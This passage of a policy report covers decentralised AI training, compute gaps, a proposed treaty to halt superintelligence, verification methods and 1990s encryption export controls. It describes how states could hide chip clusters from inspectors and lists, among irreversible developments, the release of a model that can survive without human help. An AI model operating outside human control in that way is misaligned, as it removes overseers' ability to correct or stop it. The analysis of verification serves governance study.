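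Prime Intellect next tried reinforcement learning, which suits slow connections better because much of the work is generating attempts at problems, and contributors can do that with a slightly outdated copy of the model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how an open network trained a model with 32 billion weights this way. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites later tests in which the trained model seemed to do worse than the one it started from, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the network. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional centralised setting.

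Covenant-72B was a harder test because strangers could join without approval. A participant might send useless numbers or copy someone else's work, so a program called a validator checked the contributions. It measured whether a participant's changes made the model better at predicting text, and whether they helped more on text assigned to that participant than on other text. It gave a negative score to changes that helped more on other text, which suggested copying. The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network, to coordinate participants and reward useful work.

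Covenant-72B came much closer to ordinary models of its size. The table compares it with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, and with K2, an open model with 65 billion weights from the LLM360 project.

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 1.1 trillion tokens | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
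| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

By the same arithmetic, K2 used about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP and LLaMA-2-70B about 8.4 × 10^23, so Covenant-72B did well for its compute. But Lidin and colleagues say that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models learned from different text. Covenant-72B used a newer collection than LLaMA-2-70B did, and Patel and Han's experiments suggest that better text alone can make training several times more efficient. That advantage could hide a loss of quality from training over slow internet connections. Covenant-72B also only matched a model from 2023, which left it well behind the best models of 2026.

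Lidin and colleagues call their run the largest of its kind. 0G Labs (2026), a rival blockchain company, disputes this in a press release and claims to have trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025. It also promises to train the model again in public and release its weights, which would let outsiders check how good it is.

### The distance from the frontier

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier models. Covenant-72B barely changed that, because it used roughly a thousandth as much as xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed in mid-2026 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The true gap is probably wider, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and companies seldom disclose the compute behind newer models. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, as they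 have since 2020, the largest run of March 2026 would have used about 3,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

Epoch AI also found that the largest internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. If internet and frontier runs both kept growing at their current rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But the twentyfold rate is measured from tiny early experiments. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and appeared about sixteen months later. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than frontier runs. Two runs are too few to show that growth has slowed, but they give no sign that the gap is closing.

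The size these networks can reach depends on how many chips people will contribute. Epoch AI uses Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, as one guide. At its peak speed, the project would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days, twice the European compute threshold and close to the compute used to train the largest models of 2023 and 2024. This estimate may be too high, since Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation is a very different workload from AI training.

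Epoch AI's more optimistic comparison is with Bitcoin, whose equipment and buildings are worth about as much as a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Such a data centre could train a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's specialised chips cannot train a language model, so the two are comparable only in value. People also bought those chips because mining was profitable. Epoch AI concludes that internet training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold in the coming years but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

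Covenant-72B had at least 70 participants over its whole run. To repeat a run of Grok 4's size in ninety days, a network would need about 9,000 such participants, each running eight B200s without a break at 40 per cent of full speed. (A B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100.) Epoch AI's extrapolation suggests that training across so many sites would take six times the compute, which would raise the number to more than 50,000.

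These participants were not using spare home computers either. Under DiLoCo, each participant must hold a complete copy of the model, and 72 billion weights at 16 bits each take up about 144 gigabytes, several times the memory of a gaming card. The company Pluralis Research divides the model among participants so that smaller machines can join. It has used a volunteer network to train a model with 7.5 billion weights, about a tenth the size of Covenant-72B.

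### One company with several sites

Frontier companies spread training over several sites too, mainly because few places can supply enough electricity. Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Kryś and colleagues propose calling this "distributed" training and reserving "decentralised" for runs that use chips supplied by a community and have no central coordinator.

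A rich company could link its data centres with dedicated optical fibre instead of using the public internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a training run that would draw ten gigawatts from 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The sites could exchange results after every batch, as chips in one building do, and training would take at most 5 per cent longer. The network would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get the power, because it is simpler to run.

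Methods like DiLoCo, which make training over slow connections practical, can help these companies as well as volunteers. Google has also adapted DiLoCo to deal with broken hardware. Usually, one failed chip can stop all the others, and with enough chips something is always failing. Google's version, Decoupled DiLoCo, divides the chips into groups that keep working when another group has a problem. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, dividing them into sixteen groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40 to 86 per cent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method was also used to train a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, with no loss of performance on standard tests.

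When Google or OpenAI spreads a training run across several buildings, it remains responsible for the whole run, and its own government can license it, inspect it or order it to stop. A foreign government has a harder task because it must find several sites and work out that they belong to the same run. Ansari and other researchers therefore think rules based only on the size of a single cluster are insufficient.

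### Who could stop a volunteer run

A compute threshold applies to the total FLOP of a run wherever the chips are, but someone also has to carry out the legal duties. With INTELLECT-1, that would have been Prime Intellect, the company that chose the participants and wrote the software. With Covenant-72B, it is less clear who would have been responsible, because dozens of participants joined and left freely. If they had been in many countries, no single government could have ordered all of them to stop. Kryś and colleagues call this the loss of "shutdownability" and find that people who work on decentralised AI recognise the problem but have no clear solution.

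Covenant-72B still had points at which someone could have intervened. A known company designed the run, participants exchanged their results through storage from the American company Cloudflare, and the validator determined whose work counted. Kryś and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that no training project had become fully decentralised, although several developers were aiming for it.

Even Bittensor, which promises that nobody is in charge, may have been under the control of one of its founders. In April 2026 Covenant AI left the network and accused that founder, Jacob Steeves, of exercising far more control than the public image suggested. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports that Covenant AI complained of suspended payments and lost moderation rights, and that nobody had independently confirmed the allegations. If the allegations are true, one person could heavily pressure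 a project that was supposed to have no owner, and a government could pressure that person.

Volunteer projects are also hard to keep secret, because they must advertise to attract strangers with expensive hardware. Prime Intellect showed INTELLECT-1's progress on a public website and thanked its contributors in its report, though many appear only under pseudonyms. Covenant AI counted its participants from public blockchain records. Both projects then published their weights. A group that wanted secrecy could admit only people it trusted, but it would then have far fewer chips. Large volunteer runs may be hard to stop, but they are easy to find out about, so the trace premise is weaker for them than the absence of a big building suggests.

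Training over the internet also gives little support to the equipment premise. Low-communication methods let people use scattered chips but don't reduce the number they need, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain useful. A state that controls the sale of advanced chips also limits how many a volunteer network can collect.

Volunteer networks could matter more for access to open-weight models. Covenant-72B used about a seventh of the compute behind DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can already download, so a small developer currently gains little from such a network. That would change if large companies stopped publishing their weights or governments prevented them from doing so. Epoch AI expects volunteer networks to keep producing larger open models, some way behind the frontier, and thinks this limits which sizes of model can be controlled by rules aimed at large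 data centres.

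## Secret development: past weapons programmes and a proposed AI treaty

Unlike a volunteer network, which has to advertise for hardware, a state can build its own site, choose its staff and punish anyone who talks. History can partly show how long such a project could stay hidden, because governments and armed groups have already worked in secret on technology that also has civilian uses. Biology is the closest comparison to AI because it needs nothing as large as a uranium enrichment plant, and the same building can produce vaccines or weapons.

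### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, forbids states to develop or stockpile biological weapons. It gave nobody the right to inspect a suspect site, but a state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the convention while greatly expanding the work it had promised to end. Much of this work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that officially made medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people and the whole programme about 60,000.

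Western governments had clues. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and many Western scientists believed them. Satellites could photograph the programme's buildings but not the work inside them. The civilian half of the programme stayed hidden until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. His account led the British and American governments to press for visits to suspect sites, and the visits began in January 1991. Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and supplied much more detail. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme the same year.

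A state therefore used a plausible civilian purpose to hide the work of tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites for about fifteen years, even though the work left plenty of physical traces. The case provides little evidence about how well inspections work, because there were none, but it does suggest that people may reveal what satellites cannot. That can take fifteen years, which would be far too slow for a treaty on AI, where a rival might need only months to gain a dangerous lead.

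### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement that turned to mass violence in the early 1990s. It had about 10,000 followers in Japan, some of them trained scientists, and estimates of its wealth range from several hundred million dollars to a billion. Its members spent years trying to make biological weapons and released what they had made several times, but investigators have not linked any deaths to these attempts. Its chemical weapons killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995, far fewer than its leaders had planned to kill.

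Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 study. They attributed Aum's failures with biological weapons largely to a lack of practical skill, which scientists usually learn by working beside someone who already has it. Aum's leaders also promoted people for their loyalty, and secrecy kept its scientists from asking outsiders for help. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar conclusion in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which compares Aum with several state programmes. Danzig and his colleagues still warned against assuming that the next group would fail too.

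The police also noticed Aum. By late 1994 they had chemical evidence from soil near one of its compounds, but they moved cautiously, partly because Japanese law strongly protected religious bodies. Aum's leaders ordered the subway attack when they expected a raid.

Aum's failure supports Goertzel and Pitt's observation that violent groups seldom turn published science into something that works. But this pattern may not fully apply to AI. Aum had to make its weapons itself, whereas a programmer can start with a working model that someone else has published, as the s1 team did. A programmer can also run a test and see the score within minutes.

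### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a worldwide ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. They want the United States and China to lead a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. They think building it with present methods could lead to human extinction, and that the halt might have to last for decades. They accept that neither government is ready to sign.

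Their draft sorts training runs by size. The projects in the last column show where the lines would fall.

| Size of training run | Rule | Past projects of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Karpathy's January nanochat run (4.3 × 10^19), Vergnes's model (1.5 × 10^21) |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance and monitoring | INTELLECT-1 (6 × 10^22), Covenant-72B (4.8 × 10^23) |
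| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24), Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) |

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Under the proposed treaty, people could keep using these models, but nobody could use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. The s1 project used about a ten-thousandth of that limit, so similarly small changes would remain legal.

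The proposed treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a registered and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using fast 8-bit arithmetic, could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent of full speed, the same amounts of computation would take 18 days and five years. Chips in different buildings would count as one cluster if their owners linked them to work together. Covenant AI expected each participant in its volunteer run to have at least eight B200s, which alone would exceed the limit.

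Because algorithmic progress would steadily weaken these limits, the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training outside monitored sites, chip manufacturing and more efficient AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

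### Checking compliance

Each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into registered sites and list their chips, and would then update the list every 90 days. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join.

Inspectors would also have to know what the registered chips were doing. Before a run between the two thresholds, the developer would submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign of illegal research. Elsewhere, operators could connect chips with cables too slow for ordinary training but fast enough for inference, which needs far less traffic between chips.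 DiLoCo and similar training methods weaken that check because they reduce the traffic that training needs.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six kinds of check in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and argue that each, if fully developed, could expose a violation on its own.

| Check | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The chip records what it runs | A rival may have designed or altered the chip |
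| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the work the owner declared | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips worked, and inspectors repeat samples of the declared work | A small amount of hidden work may go unnoticed |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to inspectors in confidence | Participants may be few and loyal |
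| Interviews | Inconsistent answers expose a lie | Participants may lie well |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted messages and cyber operations | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

Engineers still have to build or test much of the equipment for the technical checks. Ansari likewise found that the hardware methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. He argues that inspectors' devices need only show when somebody has tried to break into them, not keep everybody out. Checks that depend on people could begin much sooner.

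To make whistleblowing effective, Baker and colleagues would let employees see some of what their employer had declared, so that they could recognise false statements. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a state to silence them. The MIRI draft adds asylum for whistleblowers and their families and cancels any contract that forbids them to speak. Pasechnik had none of this help, and such measures might produce a defector in less than fifteen years. However, an AI project would have far fewer people who could defect. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, whereas tens of thousands worked for Biopreparat.

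Research is harder to check than training, but the most capable researchers are scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview these people and track when they change jobs. Inspectors could also work inside organisations that might easily return to forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for an illegal project or as customers looking for chips. It concludes that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs that leave much physical trace.

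If a member suspected a hidden site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to give access within 24 hours. But every member of the executive council must agree to an inspection, and the council begins with only the United States and China. Each could therefore block a search of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have used its veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, since stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters majority of its council. Yet no state requested one in that convention's first 25 years. The other side could still learn something from a refusal, and both countries would keep using their own intelligence services.

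### What a state, a company and a small group would need

A state could break the agreement more easily than anyone else. It could stockpile chips before the treaty took effect, protect a site as a military secret and order its officials not to look. The number of chips it needed would depend on its aim. A thousand H100s at 40 per cent of full speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in about a month. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take 100,000 of them about five months.

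Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but that it is unclear whether inspectors could find one with 1,000 and unlikely that they could find one with fewer than 100. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is more cautious, finding that nobody could fully rule out even a 100,000-chip cluster if a state deliberately hid it. Using production and ownership records, its researchers traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the company that owned them, and they think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. That figure limits the size of any single hidden cluster, but it is far more chips than a state would need.

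Power use is another clue. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A state could try to generate that power itself, since some aircraft carrier reactors are powerful enough. It might also put the chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a working underwater site might escape detection completely, but that satellites monitoring shipyards and cable-laying vessels would probably detect its construction. The paper describes this as a much harder way to cheat than the alternatives. A state would also have to explain where its best researchers had gone.

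The clearest risk from a state is therefore a project of about a thousand chips, which might escape notice and could break the 10^24 limit within weeks. The resulting model might not be dangerous, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous with current methods, to leave room for some cheating and progress. That margin would shrink if secret researchers also found better methods.

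A company already has chips and skilled staff, but it would have to deceive its own government as well as foreign inspectors. It might describe a training run as something else or slip extra work into a declared one. Electricity bills, cloud records and accounts could then contradict its story. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. Employees could also leave and talk, and a court can seize the company's assets. If the government helped the company cheat, foreign inspectors would face the same problem as with a secret state project.

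A small group could own 16 H100s without registering them. The chips would draw about 20 kilowatts, too little to pick out from the air. Records of chip sales, an informer or a sting might reveal the group, but Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would be reliable when only a few people know the secret. Their scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else. The main protection against a small group is that 16 chips cannot train a dangerous model in a reasonable time. Better training methods would gradually remove that protection, and the release of a dangerous open-weight model could remove it at once.

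### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett, who helped write the draft agreement, describes fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI later. He rates how easily governments could undo each one.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Owners learn to defeat the monitoring of their chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states do not credibly threaten to punish violations |
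| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips become too hard to track; new chip production becomes too hard to track; training across scattered sites becomes practical; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; relations between the major powers change for the worse |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Methods keep improving; new approaches need much less training compute; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases such a model; someone releases a model that can survive without human help |

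All five developments in the bottom row involve ideas or weights, which people can copy. Barnett's list therefore gives most support to the copying premise, while the problems he thinks governments could reverse are mainly political. His ratings are judgements, and some are open to dispute. For example, he writes that spreading chips very widely might be effectively irreversible, but Scher and colleagues note that AI chips usually remain useful for only a few years. A hidden stockpile would therefore lose much of its value unless its owner could replace the chips.

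Training a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse, even if the developer never releases it. Developers save many copies during training, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a small drive. A company that deleted every copy could not prove it. Governments would then have to monitor inference as well as training. Inference is much harder to monitor, because a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train may run on a few.

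Barnett wants governments to act now so that they could limit AI development later. They could track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead of buying chips. These measures would help even a government that only wanted to know who was developing what.

### Objections to a ban

Koonin's first objection is that inspectors would have far less to examine than under nuclear agreements. He is largely right about weights and research, but inspectors could still count chips.

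Koonin also points out that Iraq, Libya and North Korea all evaded nuclear inspectors for a time, yet he regards nuclear controls as a partial success. An AI agreement with similar gaps could still slow development and make cheating harder. That would not be enough for Scher and colleagues, because they believe that a single superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. A more catastrophic danger strengthens the case for a treaty, but it also means that the treaty must prevent evasion more reliably.

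His second objection concerns self-interest. States tend to keep agreements that require little sacrifice, and he cites the weak results of climate treaties and repeated violations of the bans on chemical and biological weapons. AI also brings military power, so the temptation to cheat would grow as AI improved. Open societies would comply visibly, while closed ones could choose whether to comply.

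Scher and colleagues reply that leaders would see their interests differently if they came to believe in a serious risk of extinction. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply, yet under the START treaty of 1991 each let the other inspect its nuclear forces. This precedent suggests that rivals can accept inspections, but that such arrangements may not last. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that Russia later suspended its participation in the successor treaty, New START, and accused the United States of breaking it.

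Gan (2026) uses an economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* to examine how long two rivals would keep a pause. In the model, cooperation is possible while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither side more than it gains from the agreement. If the world keeps adding compute during the pause, a cheater needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In one example, cooperation lasts just under 19 months, or almost 32 months if both sides also carry out verified safety research and monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on assumed values and are not forecasts, but they suggest that limiting chip production would help a pause last. The MIRI draft would allow its executive council to impose such a limit.

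Koonin adds that voters would not give up better medicines and faster economic growth for long. Under the draft, people could keep using existing models and develop specialised ones, which partly answers this objection. But they would still have to give up whatever benefits more capable general models could bring, because of a danger many of them might doubt. Koonin prefers narrow agreements on uses such as autonomous weapons, the design of biological weapons and attacks on nuclear command systems.

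Members would also have to ban people from publishing, funding or even teaching certain research, and a researcher might not know in advance whether an idea was covered. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They propose keeping the banned area narrow and offering affected scientists other work, as an international centre did for former Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. Biologists voluntarily accepted limits on some genetic experiments after a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, but they had helped to set those limits, whereas the AI rules would carry criminal penalties. Barnett found that about half of 36 past innovations needed little hardware, so officials would have to watch people as well as machines.

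The agreement would also concentrate power. Two governments would control its executive council, approve other countries' training runs and collect information on researchers. Members could respond to a suspected violation with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, a handful of people at one company might control a superintelligence. That is a reason to fear having no treaty, but it does not protect smaller countries from the two governments in charge. Baker and colleagues suggest more direct safeguards. Inspectors would see only the information they needed, small projects would be exempt, and disabling a data centre would require several parties' approval.

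Goertzel and Pitt feared that a ban would leave AI to its least careful developers, and Koonin expects restrictions to bind mainly those who obey them. The Soviet programme supports part of this worry, since it was secret and had a deadly accident for which the public was given a false explanation. The worry applies especially to a ban in only one country. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

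An agreement that also controlled chips would make it harder for a careless state to take the lead, because the state would need a large hidden cluster as well as the will to cheat. The agreement would do less to stop a careless small group, which could work below the hardware limit. That group would have much less compute than a company and fewer colleagues to learn from, which might delay it for years. The delay would be shorter if others kept publishing better methods and more capable weights.

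## Encryption software under US arms export rules

In the 1990s, the United States set a precedent for limits on what people may publish when it tried to stop the export of encryption software by treating it as a weapon. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. All four premises of the argument about AI were also true of this software: a small team could write it, it ran on any computer, it left no trace that a satellite could see, and anyone could copy it.

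### The Munitions List

American law lets the President list military goods that nobody may export without a licence. The State Department ran this Munitions List, which covered tanks, body armour and military radar. It also covered any software that could keep information secret, as the federal judge Richey (1996) recorded in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. Congress had barred the courts from reviewing the department's decision that a product belonged on the list. The government could separately impose secrecy orders on encryption inventions, but the export rules applied to far more people.

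Officials wanted to protect their ability to read foreign communications. They argued that the spread of encryption products would make it easier for armies, terrorists and drug smugglers to hide what they were saying. Officials could achieve this aim even if some people abroad had strong encryption, as long as most of the people American agencies listened to kept using weak encryption or none.

### PGP and the printed code

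Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) explains that he hurried to release it in 1991 because a bill before the Senate included a clause saying that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read their users' messages. He wanted people to have PGP before the government could suppress such software. The clause failed soon after the release.

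In June 1991 somebody posted PGP to Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups. Zimmermann said that others had posted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*, but federal prosecutors began investigating him for illegal export in 1993. The journalist Charles Arthur gave the maximum sentence as 51 months in prison.

Prosecutors dropped the case against Zimmermann in January 1996 and gave no reason. His lawyer offered several guesses in *News Release* (Dubois, 1996). Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or the government might have feared a court ruling that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Dubois also warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal.

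By 1994, according to Zimmermann, PGP had become the worldwide standard for encrypting email. Volunteers in many countries had rewritten so much of it that very little of his own code was left. He thought publicity from the investigation had made PGP more popular. But the law still frightened people within its reach. Zimmermann left Hal Finney, a volunteer in the United States who had worked on PGP's second version, out of the 1994 acknowledgements to protect him from prosecutors.

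Zimmermann also published PGP as a printed book of source code, the text that programmers write and read. A program called a compiler turns it into object code, which a computer can run. He knew that readers could scan the pages back into a computer, and he thought the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library.

In 1994 an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department whether *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several strong encryption methods, could be exported. The department said it could. When Karn asked about a diskette containing the same code, the department ruled that the diskette was a munition.

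PGP's publisher later used the exemption for books to export an entire program. The mailing-list post *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997) describes how the company printed the source code of PGP 5.0 and legally shipped copies to Europe, where people scanned them and recovered the code in electronic form.

### The transfer to the Commerce Department in 1996

In November 1996 President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. In a memorandum, he cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the importance of the market to the American economy (Clinton, 1996, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The Commerce Department took over the licensing under a rule published on 30 December (Federal Register, 1996).

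The transfer changed less than it seemed to. Clinton's order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), let the State, Defense, Energy and Justice Departments all review licence applications. It also denied encryption software the exemptions that other software on the Commerce Department's list received if it was publicly available or if foreign suppliers already offered the same thing. Clinton wrote that exporting encryption software could do harm even where comparable products existed abroad, and that courts could not examine the facts about foreign products without exposing secrets. Putting encryption source code on a website counted as exporting it unless the person who posted it took steps to keep foreigners out.

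The order also encouraged "key recovery", in which someone keeps a spare copy of each user's key that the authorities can demand. Clinton insisted that the government was controlling encryption software for what it did rather than for any information it conveyed. This mattered because three people were already in court arguing that the rules restricted their freedom of speech.

### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

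The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are most suspicious of "prior restraint", which requires people to get official permission before they publish. The three plaintiffs argued that source code was speech and that export licensing was a prior restraint.

Karn sued over his diskette and lost in March 1996. Judge Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protected the code. He upheld the export control because the government's reason for it, protecting its intelligence work, was unrelated to the ideas the code expressed. Karn objected that the same code was already available abroad. Richey replied that courts should leave this foreign policy question to the President, and that without the control even more encryption products would reach foreign intelligence targets.

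In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back without deciding who was right, because Clinton had meanwhile moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Karn writes in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that he let the court dismiss the case after the rules of January 2000 gave him practically everything he wanted.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules covered encryption software but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short number from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. To show that the distinction made no sense, he wrote Snuffle, a method of turning almost any such function into an encryption system. Its source code filled less than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, his academic paper or a set of instructions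 in English. It withdrew the claim about the paper in 1995, after he sued.

Judge Patel, of the district court in California, sided with Bernstein three times. She held in April 1996 that source code was speech. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, she found the arms rules to be an unlawful prior restraint, and in August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules.

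The government appealed, and the appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999). Writing for the majority, Judge Fletcher compared source code to the equations mathematicians use to state an idea precisely. The government argued that code was different because it could operate a machine. Fletcher answered that programmers also write code for other people to read, and that speech does not lose its protection because it has a practical function. She faulted the licensing system because it applied directly to scientific expression, let officials refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security, and gave applicants neither a firm deadline for a decision nor a right to go to court.

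Her ruling was narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she took no position on object code. A government could have met some of her objections by adding deadlines and court review. In his dissent, Judge Nelson compared source code to a tool for building a machine. He wrote that a few academics might use encryption code to discuss ideas, but the overwhelming majority of people wanted it to keep their messages secret.

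On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the ruling, Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and in April 2000 the appeal court sent the case back without rehearing it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein continued the case because he considered the new rules still too burdensome. On his website, cr.yp.to, he writes that the government backed away from them at a hearing in October 2002. The district court then dismissed the case because it was not yet ripe for a decision, leaving it without a final appellate ruling.

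The third plaintiff, Peter Junger, was a law professor in Ohio who wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Commerce Department officials told him he could export a printed chapter containing code, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. In 2000 the appeal court for his region held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas (Martin, 2000). The court added that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that the rule would be an effective remedy. It sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new rules.

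Fletcher's opinion is more famous, but her court withdrew it. Martin's opinion was never withdrawn. It gives programmers a right to make the government justify its rule, which is much narrower than a right to publish any code they like. Both judges wrote about text that people can read, and no court has yet decided whether model weights are speech.

SAN (2026), a US news outlet, writes that the court finding that code was speech pushed Clinton to make the 1996 transfer. This is possible, since Judge Patel had made that finding seven months earlier. But Clinton did not mention the case in his order, and Patel struck down the arms rules only after he had signed it. The courts more plausibly influenced the second change, in January 2000, when the government had lost before Judge Fletcher and faced a rehearing, though it also had commercial reasons to act.

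### The rules of 2000

In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed people to export publicly available source code without a review, as long as they sent the department a copy or the web address. The exemption applied to code that others could use commercially without paying a fee. The Federal Register (2000) explained it partly as a response to open-source development. Companies selling finished products also benefited. The law firm Reed Smith (2000) told its clients that a mass-market product with a key longer than 64 bits would need no licence after one official review.

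Eleven years later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped its remaining control over publicly available encryption object code when the matching source code already qualified for the exemption. The agency reasoned that anyone could download such software anyway, so ending the control would have "no effect on export control policy" (BIS, 2011).

### What the controls achieved

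The controls weakened the encryption in commercial products. From 1992 the government readily approved mass-market software for export if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, few enough for a computer to try them all. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10^26 times as long as trying every 40-bit key. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted by the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

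CDT, which campaigned against the controls, complained in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) that foreign customers got weak encryption by default because American companies dominated the market for hardware and software. Fletcher quotes a National Research Council report in which software sellers said they avoided criticising the licensing system because they depended on its officials.

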